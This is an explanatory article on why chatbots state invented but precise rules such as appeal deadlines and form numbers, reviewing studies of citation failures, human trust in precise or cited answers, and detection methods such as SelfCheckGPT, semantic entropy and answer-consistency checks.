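Most of these tests use questions that contain no mistakes, but Which? planted one in its 2025 test by asking, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British tax-free savings account, and the annual limit was £20,000 per person. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure and gave advice on investing the money. Somebody who followed it could have paid in £5,000 too much and broken the tax authority's rules.

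Search may not help much with this kind of error. The question is about how to invest, so a model would naturally search for investment advice, and most pages about investing aren't written to correct a mistaken allowance. The answers about Utah's four digits suggest the same thing, since the models mostly reported the rule when the question was about it. ChatGPT may also have answered without searching, since Which? notes that AI tools often have web search turned off by default.

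ISD's results look much better for questions with false premises. The team also asked five leading questions about each state, such as "Why is Michigan against cleaning its voter rolls?" The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of the 300 English answers and affirmed it in only 4. But fact-checkers have written about election fraud claims for years, and a model can find their articles or reproduce what they said from its training data. Nobody publishes a fact-check of the claim that the ISA allowance is £25,000, or that a particular housing board allows 28 days to appeal. De la Fuente and colleagues likewise doubt that their result extends to local or little-known claims.

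Which? does not report asking the £25,000 question again in its 2026 test. It did ask how many ISAs a person can invest in, and Copilot mentioned an upcoming cut to the annual allowance. Copilot could evidently find information about the allowance when asked about the accounts themselves. All five tools scored lower overall in 2026, with ChatGPT falling from 64% to 60% and Perplexity from 71% to 60%. The questions and marking criteria had changed, so the lower scores don't show that the tools got worse.

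### Sources that do not support the claim

Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant to appeal within 28 days and cites the board's "Guide to Transfer Appeals". If the board never published such a guide, the citation is a reference failure. If the guide exists but gives a limit of 14 days, or no limit, the citation is a content failure. The tenant can discover a reference failure by trying to open the guide, but has to read it to discover a content failure.

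Fan and colleagues measured both kinds in the main part of HalluHard (February 2026). The legal questions came mostly from an existing collection and from American bar exams. One is whether a court can hear a witness repeat what the defendant said about his travel plans the night before the crime. The medical questions were based on official guidelines, such as those of NICE, which advises the health service in England. Another language model wrote two natural follow-up questions in each conversation. The models being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the sources for up to five claims from each answer. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed.

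| Model | Legal, no search | Legal, with search | Medical, no search | Medical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 35.6% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% | 85.6% | 29.2% |

Search helped both models a great deal with medical guidelines. On legal cases it helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, whose small increase could easily be chance. Even with search, about three in ten of Claude's claims failed, and a larger share of GPT-5.2's did. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2, have replaced both, so these failure rates are probably too high for current chatbots.

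A failed claim can still be true. The judge in the legal part failed a citation if any detail, such as the year, was wrong, and failed a description if the source supported only part of it. The decision that Sentinel misdated by a year would therefore count as a reference failure. As a result, the rates are higher than the share of claims that would mislead a reader. They measure whether a reader could rely on the source as cited, which is what someone checking a deadline needs to know.

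Fan and colleagues report separate rates for the two kinds of failure only on research questions, which ask about the content of scientific papers. A claim that fails in both ways is counted in both columns.

| Model | Reference failures, no search | Reference failures, with search | Content failures, no search | Content failures, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
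| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented or garbled references. It was less effective against content failures, which were also more common in the other subjects. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because titles appear all over the web, while details often appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Similarly, if a housing board publishes its appeal rules as a PDF, a chatbot could find and cite the right document but still have to guess the deadline.

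Claude's lower rate may partly reflect its choice of sources. It cited far more encyclopedias than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia articles are plainly written and easy to summarise. But a tenant who needs an appeal deadline is better off with a link to the board's own rules than with a faithful summary of a general article about housing appeals.

An early 2026 study for The New York Times, cited by States United, found that the AI Overviews in ordinary Google searches often cited pages that did not support their statements. The rate was between 37% and 56%, depending on the model behind the summaries. The questions were about general subjects. An unsupported statement may still be true, but many people will take the link beside it as proof.

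### More reasoning and longer conversations

Fan and colleagues tested whether a model makes fewer unsupported claims on the legal questions, without search, when it reasons for longer before it answers.

| Model and reasoning effort | Claims that failed | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 920 |
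| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2 did much better with some reasoning than with none, but adding more helped unevenly, and Claude hardly improved. DeepSeek's reasoning model did about as badly as its ordinary one, with rates of 55.7% and 56.4%.

Fan and colleagues' explanation is that more reasoning leads to longer, more detailed answers, with more claims that can go wrong. Longer answers would raise the percentage of claims that fail only if the extra claims were more likely to be wrong than the rest, which is plausible if a model gives the well-known cases first and then adds obscure ones. But even at a constant percentage, a longer answer can contain more errors. The team collected 1,184 claims from Claude at low effort and 1,454 at high effort, and the number that failed rose from about 547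 to about 651. A tenant who uses a model that reasons harder may get an appeal letter that is better argued but contains an additional invented rule.

Reasoning can help a model detect that it has no source for "28 days", or that a page is about another county, but it can't supply a missing fact. The model has to open the board's page to find the limit.

The failure rate on legal, medical and research questions rose as the conversation went on. Part of the rise probably came from models repeating their own wrong references, but most models repeated fewer than one in ten of them. The follow-up questions may also have contributed. The model that wrote the legal questions had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, so later questions may have asked for details that fewer sources contain.

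In programming, the other subject in HalluHard, the rate fell in later turns. Those conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent things. A tenant's questions, by contrast, tend to call for more specifics as the conversation goes on, moving from how to appeal to which form to use, where to send it and what happens if it arrives a day late.

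## Why people believe precise false rules

A person who names an exact deadline has usually looked it up. A clerk at the housing board who isn't sure of the time limit will probably say "about a month, I think" or ask a colleague, because a tenant who loses an appeal through his mistake may complain about him. When the clerk does say "28 days", the tenant can reasonably infer that he knows. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that more precise numerical estimates tended to be more accurate, and that the people who gave them tended to be more confident. Precision also carried some information that people's ratings of their own confidence did not.

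Precision is a much weaker sign of knowledge in a language model than in a clerk. A model can write an exact value as easily as a vague one, whether or not it has learned the board's rule, and the usual ways of marking answers favour the exact one. A tenant who trusts "28 days" because it is exact is judging the model as they would judge a clerk.

### Exact numbers as a sign of confidence

InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013) describes two experiments in which Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this rule of thumb. In the first, 187 undergraduates read ten questions with numerical answers and judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who gave answers like "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 paid participants guessed prices in a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is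 Right*. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63, and chose who would advise them in later rounds, preferring people who had given more exact figures.

People tend to follow whoever shows more confidence, a tendency called the "confidence heuristic". Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2019) studied it in pairs where only one member had strong information about the right answer. The effect was about as strong when the pairs communicated by computer as when they met face to face, so it seems to depend more on words than on voice or posture. The member with strong evidence also typically suggested an answer first, which may itself persuade. A chatbot nearly always suggests an answer first, because users come to it for one.

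Precise advice can also have more influence on what people decide. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze and Loschelder, 2020) tested this in a preregistered study of 195 people. As advice became more precise, people's use of it rose or stayed the same. Those who used it more also rated its quality higher, which fits the idea that people take precision as a sign of quality. But the experiment didn't vary perceived quality directly, so it can't prove that higher perceived quality led people to use the advice more.

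There are two main explanations for why exact numbers influence people more than round ones, and they have different implications for chatbots. In five studies reported in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), Janiszewski and Uy found that people adjusting a given number moved less far from it when it was precise than when it was round. They suggest that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale, in cents rather than dollars, so the same number of mental steps covers less distance. If so, the effect shouldn't depend on where the number came from.

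Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, argue that the source of a precise number matters. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume a cooperative speaker says only what he knows to be accurate and gives no more detail than is useful. To test this, they asked 112 Americans to estimate what a retailer had paid for a DVD drive that it sold for either $30 or $29.75. When the retailer gave the price, participants' estimates averaged $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. When a computer program appeared to calculate the price as an average from three shops, the estimates averaged $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, and precision had no reliable effect.

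I doubt this result means that people will ignore the precision of a chatbot's answer just because a chatbot is a computer program. The participants could see that an average of three prices can come to $29.75 without anybody choosing that figure. A chatbot answers the tenant's own question in full sentences, much as the clerk would. These experiments compared exact and round numbers from people, shops and a price calculator, but not from chatbots, so we don't know whether people read a chatbot's precision as they would a clerk's.

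Precision also has to be relevant to the question to influence people's answers. Zhang and Schwarz told another group that the fifth-ranked player on a basketball list had a shooting percentage of either 50% or 50.2%. Participants' average guess for the eighth-ranked player was 41.0% after the round figure and 47.3% after the precise one. For the player ranked 108th, the precise figure had no reliable effect. A deadline's precision seems extremely relevant, since the tenant needs to know the exact day.

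All of these experiments varied precision directly, but only in quantities, so their results apply more to "28 days" than to "form HB-7", which has no round version.

### Why extra details persuade

Research on witnesses is closer to the form number example. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes experiments that he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. In one, students read about a criminal trial in which two eyewitnesses disagreed about whether the defendant was the culprit. The defence witness said the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". In versions where the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items, 47% of the students voted to convict when the defence witness was vague, but only 6% did when she named the sweets and the drink.

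The students seem to have inferred that a witness who remembered the Milk Duds would also remember the face. This is a poor inference. Bell cites a 1981 study in which people who correctly identified a culprit had worse memory for peripheral details than those who did not.

The detail had no significant effect when nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, but it mattered when the other witness had visibly failed to supply it. The tenant may be in a similar position if a neighbour says "I think you get about a month, but I don't remember if there's a form", and the chatbot names form HB-7. The neighbour could seem less reliable even if everything they said was right. However, the evidence is mixed. In four later studies, Bell and a co-author found that minor details had no significant effect on how honest a person seemed.

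Extra details should make people more cautious, because every one of them can be wrong. As Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews, "it's easier to be wrong, the more specific you are". Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant to appeal within 28 days, counted from the date on the letter, on form HB-7, to the appeals officer, and adds that the board accepts late appeals in cases of illness. If each of these five details has a 90% chance of being true, and the details are independent, the chance that all five are true is

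0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. The next table gives the chance that a whole answer is true for other numbers of details.

| Independent details | Each 80% likely | Each 90% likely | Each 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 90% |

The details in a real answer are rarely independent. A model that has learned the board's appeals page may get all five right, while one that hasn't may get several wrong at once. If each of five details is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 90% if the errors always occur together and 50% if no two ever do. However the errors overlap, the whole answer can't be more likely to be true than its least likely detail.

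People often judge a claim more likely when it includes more detail, although adding a detail can't make a claim more likely. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most people judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and explained it mainly by the added detail making the description a better match for Linda. Some of the effect may come from wording, since a reader can take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist.

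The form number may work in the same way. "Appeal within 28 days on form HB-7" looks more like an official rule than "appeal within 28 days", but is less likely to be true. The Linda problem tests the effect of added detail rather than numerical precision. Its participants also compare two descriptions, whereas the tenant usually sees only one.

### The official tone

An invented rule can also borrow features that readers associate with real ones. In a letter from a housing board, each of these features normally reflects work that somebody has done:

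- A section number refers to a text that a legislature or the board has adopted.
- "Must" marks a duty that somebody has the power to impose.
- A named form suggests that staff designed it and expect to receive it.
- A list of exceptions suggests that the drafters thought about difficult cases.

A model can produce all of them from the common wording of rules, just as it can write "within N days" without having learned N. People can too, as *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* showed with invented rules about retirement accounts. But a person who makes up a section number risks being caught, and most people don't know legal drafting well enough to do it convincingly.

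Exceptions are especially misleading because they look like caution. "You have 28 days, or 42 if you were in hospital" sounds more careful than "you have 28 days". But the exception only limits the rule. It doesn't show whether the model is sure of the rule, and it gives the tenant a second deadline that may be wrong.

A model can also make a claim sound official by leaving out who said it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT and two Google tools about 300 documents on the American legal battle over TikTok. A single annotator judged that 12 of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a document's purpose or audience without support, or stated an opinion as fact, as when a senator's view of TikTok became a plain statement about its dangers. If an advice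 charity's page suggests appealing within 28 days to be safe, the same kind of error would turn the suggestion into "you must appeal within 28 days", a rule that isn't in the source even though the number is.

It is uncertain how much each of these features adds to belief. The experiments on detail used prices, distances and witnesses, not regulations, so applying their results to section numbers and the word "must" is an inference.

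### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Across two experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old by now.

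When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their ratings reached an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance (0.5). The models' own probabilities, which the readers could not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about reliability that the probabilities contained.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, partly because of the study's design. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the two models that answered them were right only about half the time, and readers had little reason to expect such hard questions. The poor AUC is better evidence that readers misjudged the answers, because it doesn't depend on their guessing the overall success rate.

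The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the third kind. Length isn't the same as precision, though a longer explanation usually has room for more details.

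Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied what people do with an answer as well as how they rate it. They gave 308 Americans hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional model whose answers the team had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. The answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta.

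| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

In the first column, people agreed more with the wrong answers than with the correct ones because the team chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement in both rows and made people less curious. After a wrong answer without links, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, but only 28% did if it had one. A tenant who is given a deadline with a form number and a list of exceptions may likewise see no need to ask more.

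The largest experiments on persuasion had a similar result, though they concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by an average of 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the largest shift among the eight strategies tested.

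The team then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

This tests the effect of making more claims, not of making each one more exact. The models were also trying to change people's minds, unlike a chatbot answering a question about an appeal. But the extra claims evidently did not put participants off.

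### Links that few people open

Citations should help, because a link lets the tenant check the deadline, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment they did. Links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct ones. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages. But these links were well suited to checking because they were real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate even when Theta was wrong. A chatbot that has misread the board's website may instead link to a long page that doesn't mention the time limit.

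Participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where there was one. Some also treated links as evidence in themselves, writing that answers seemed more credible with sources. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested that reaction directly. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They saw no citations, one or five, and for some of them the links were taken at random from other people's questions.

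On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their figures support this only weakly. After they controlled for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.13, which may well be due to chance.

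Participants hovered over a citation in fewer than 10% of the answers that had one, and hovering showed only the web address. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, perhaps because they were already suspicious. But those who hovered over a random link did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

*Search Arena* (2025) provides stronger evidence that irrelevant citations can impress people. It analyses more than 12,000 votes from a site where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and choose the better one. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an automatic check examined whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. The number of irrelevant citations predicted users' preferences almost as well as the number of supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Many of these irrelevant citations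 are the kind of content failure that remained common in HalluHard even with search.

The Search Arena result is a correlation, and answers with many citations may also be better in other ways. The users were also choosing between answers rather than deciding whether to act on one.

Researchers who judge answers about science seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for scientific questions, reports that its users clearly prefer citations that support the claims they accompany. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the site's comparisons, from 102 researchers. After allowing for the length and content of the answers, it found that a typical increase in the number of citations made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a typical increase in the variety of sources made it 1.8 points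 more likely to win. These judges could open the sources and knew what a good reference looks like. Most tenants could open the board's page too, but they might not know whether the rule was current or applied to them.

### When exactness and confidence backfire

Research on price negotiations suggests that a very exact opening offer can work less well on experts than on amateurs, presumably because experts know that nobody could justify the last few digits. Schultze and Loschelder looked for a similar effect in advice and did not find one. Their study didn't settle how housing lawyers would react, but a lawyer who knows that the board has no numbered forms would reject "HB-7" at once, and the tenant doesn't know that.

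Zhang and Schwarz also found in earlier work that a precise number loses its influence when its source seems untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent. Language models' reputation for hallucinating might therefore partly protect people from believing their invented rules.

Confidence can also count against a source. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who do well on a test of reflective thinking tend to read a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of incompetence, while less reflective people read it as expertise. The reversal disappears when the situation suggests that certainty is possible, as it probably does with deadlines. Unlike next year's house prices, the board's time limit is a fixed fact that someone could know, so a confident answer about it shouldn't alarm even a reflective tenant.

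The same research found that advisers can seem more expert if their confidence varies between predictions. A chatbot that was sure of the appeal process could therefore admit that it was unsure of the deadline without necessarily losing credibility.

Hedged wording lowers people's confidence in an answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, readers were less confident in explanations that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the wording was "sure". The team then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal probabilities by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

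Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. They had a better idea of when the model might be wrong, but they didn't have a better answer. Across these experiments, when they rejected the model's choice they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A tenant is better off than these participants, because "I am not sure that it is 28 days" gives him a reason to ring the board. A hedge on every answer would be much less useful, since he wouldn't know which details to check.

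Participants in Kim and colleagues' study also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when the explanations were consistent or absent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers can rarely spot an invented deadline this way, because no other number in the answer has to agree with it.

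### What people say about their trust

Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that more than half used AI to search the web. About half of these users trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. Just over one in ten always or often relied on AI for legal advice, one in six for financial advice and one in five for medical advice. Almost half of AI users used ChatGPT, which came second from last in the accuracy test Which? ran alongside the survey.

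These figures cover AI answers in general, so they can't show whether people trust an exact deadline more than a vague one. Bad experiences change trust less than one might expect. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that the hallucinations they had encountered left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. One participant had become "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT as much as before.

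People may trust a chatbot less without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an answer about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model significantly less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but the study found no significant difference in how much they relied on its answers. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and several participants were short of time and edited little. A tenant close to a deadline may also be short of time, and send the form to the address in the answer despite doubting it.

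## Detecting inventions by asking the model again

A user can catch an invention without knowing the right answer by asking the model again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so at least two had to be wrong. If the model had learned the birthday well, it would probably have given the same date each time. Kalai and colleagues note that inconsistent answers to related questions can also reveal hallucinations.

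Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't, but only if the software picks tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls this. At a temperature of 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. At zero, it always takes the most likely token, so the model repeats a guess as consistently as a fact.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested the principle on SimpleQA, a test they created. It suits the purpose because about a third of the answers are dates and another 15% are numbers. They asked a model each question 100 times and took its most common answer. The more often that answer came up, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy, so an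 answer it gave 60 times out of 100 was right about 60% of the time.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this principle into a detector for chatbots whose internal workings outsiders can't see. It needs no reference works, only more answers from the same model:

1. The model answers the question at a temperature of zero. This is the answer to check.
2. The model answers the same question 20 more times at a temperature of 1.
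3. A language model compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples and replies "yes" or "no" to whether the sample supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. The average is the sentence's score. A score near 1 suggests an invention.

The paper also tests four other ways to make the comparison. One uses a small model trained to spot contradictions. The simplest looks for the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples. It did surprisingly well, and it suits invented form numbers. If "HB-7" appears in the first answer and in none of the others, a word count is enough to flag it.

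To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and had annotators label all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained some inaccuracy. They measured performance by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. Flagging at random would score 73%. GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 87.5% at best, and SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4%. On the harder task of picking out the accurate sentences, random flagging would score 27%, while token probabilities reached 54% and SelfCheckGPT 67%.

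Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation between the detector's passage-level scores and human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, so a good reference text, where one exists, works better than the model's own answers.

Scoring each sentence as a whole is a drawback for procedural rules, because one sentence can hold several details. For example, "Appeal within 28 days of the date on the letter, on form HB-7" gets a single score. If the samples agree on the 28 days but not on the form, the score doesn't show which detail is in doubt.

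### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and their colleagues at OATML published a more principled measure in *Nature* in 2024. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to one question differ in meaning, and ignores differences in wording. It takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "28 days" and "four weeks" go into one group, and "30 days" into another.
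3. The software computes the entropy of the groups.

The formula is

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is the natural one. In the full version, pᵢ depends on the probabilities that the model gave to the answers. OATML found that simply counting answers works about as well, and counting needs nothing but their text.

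Suppose the tenant's question gets ten answers, of which five give 28 days, three give 30 and two give 14. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

The table compares this with other possible results. Its last column assumes that the model's real probabilities match the shares in the first.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Chance that two more answers agree |
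|---|---|---|
| Five "28 days", three "30 days", two "14 days" | 1.03 | 38% |
| Nine "28 days", one "30 days" | 0.33 | 82% |
| Ten "28 days" | 0 | 100% |
| Ten different form numbers | 2.30 | 10% |

A system that flagged everything above 0.5 nats would catch the first and last cases and miss the other two. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether the board's limit is 28 days or 14, so the system would miss any error that the model repeats in every answer.

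An invented form number is more likely than an invented deadline to change when the model is asked again. A model that guesses "28 days" every time may still produce HB-7, HB-3 and TA-1 on successive attempts, so it makes sense to compute the entropy of each detail separately. If the form number keeps changing, a stable deadline beside it is also suspect, although the model could have learned the deadline and not the form number.

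OATML tested the method with six open models on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, reached 0.69. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity also reached 0.69, and did worse on kinds of question it had not seen in training. OATML measured the 0.79 over all wrong answers, including consistent errors that the method can't detect, so the AUC for arbitrary errors alone should be higher.

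Grouping the answers is hard to get right. When OATML asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. These answers were compatible, but the software put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty. The same can happen with deadlines. "28 days from the date on the letter" implies "28 days", but not the other way round, so a model that has learned the rule but sometimes shortens it will be scored as uncertain. Looser grouping would fix that, but it could also merge answers that give different start dates for the 28 days.

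### Later tests and cheaper versions

Semantic entropy has done much worse in later comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using five samples per question. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four models for six of the detectors.

| Detector | What it needs | Question answering | Answers from supplied documents |
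|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five more answers | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Five more answers | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Stated confidence | One more statement from the model | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Model judges its answer true or false | The probability of "false" | 0.68–0.77 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of the one answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 |
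| Probe that estimates semantic entropy | Internal activity during the one answer | 0.65–0.81 | 0.51–0.74 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's wording is according to the model's own probabilities, and calculating it takes almost no extra computation. It beat semantic entropy on all four models, which weakens the case for semantic entropy, since that method needs several times the computation. Li and colleagues likewise find that the extra computation for repeated answers is less worthwhile in question answering than in reasoning and programming.

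*BEACON* (2026) reports similar figures on its own benchmark, with an AUC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for a version of SelfCheckGPT. A detector that combined 31 signals, including semantic entropy and how stable answers were when the question was reworded, reached an AUC of 0.825. That was the new method's best run, on a benchmark its creators chose, so a user should expect a lower score.

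The gap between 0.79 and 0.6 probably has several causes. Li and colleagues used half as many samples, and some of their questions were multiple choice or came with a passage containing the answer, whereas OATML left such passages out. Their models were also newer. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers little even when they are uncertain, which gives a falsely low entropy. As its title suggests, the paper's remedy is further training that makes a model's answers more diverse. Only a developer can do that, not a tenant using a commercial chatbot.

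Other work tries to reduce the computation needed. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a single answer. In Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, such a probe performed as well as semantic entropy on one model and better on the other three.

*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a module that takes little compute and needs only text. It counts how often each word of an answer appears across the samples, and adds the counts of words with very similar meanings. This should work for synonyms such as "form" and "document", but it may be risky for deadlines. Software of this kind judges similarity by the contexts in which words appear, and "28" and "30" appear in much the same contexts. If the module treated them as near-synonyms, it would hide the disagreement between samples that could reveal an invented deadline.

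### Comparing just two answers

Kalai and colleagues tried about the simplest possible check on much stronger models. In their *Nature* paper, four leading models of the time each answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then received the question with both of its answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

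The paper gives the accuracy and an average score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting this score from the accuracy gives the error rate. For GPT-5 without the check, the error rate is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44.

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with | No answer, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
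| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven correct ones per hundred questions. That is a good tradeoff for a tenant with a deadline to meet. Accuracy among the answers GPT-5 still gave rose from about 53% to 75%. A quarter of those answers were still wrong, so two matching answers are far from proof that the answer is correct.

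Apart from any that the judge misread, the remaining errors are mostly those the model repeated when asked again. About a third of the original errors remained for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but two-thirds remained for Claude. This is probably because Claude was already declining a third of the questions, possibly the ones where its answers would have varied most. If so, asking again helps least with a model that already abstains well.

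On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, the check looks like a mistake, because all four models lost correct answers. Open rubrics reverse this. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check raised the average score for every model:

| Model | Penalty of 1 stated, no check | Penalty of 1 stated, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
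| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

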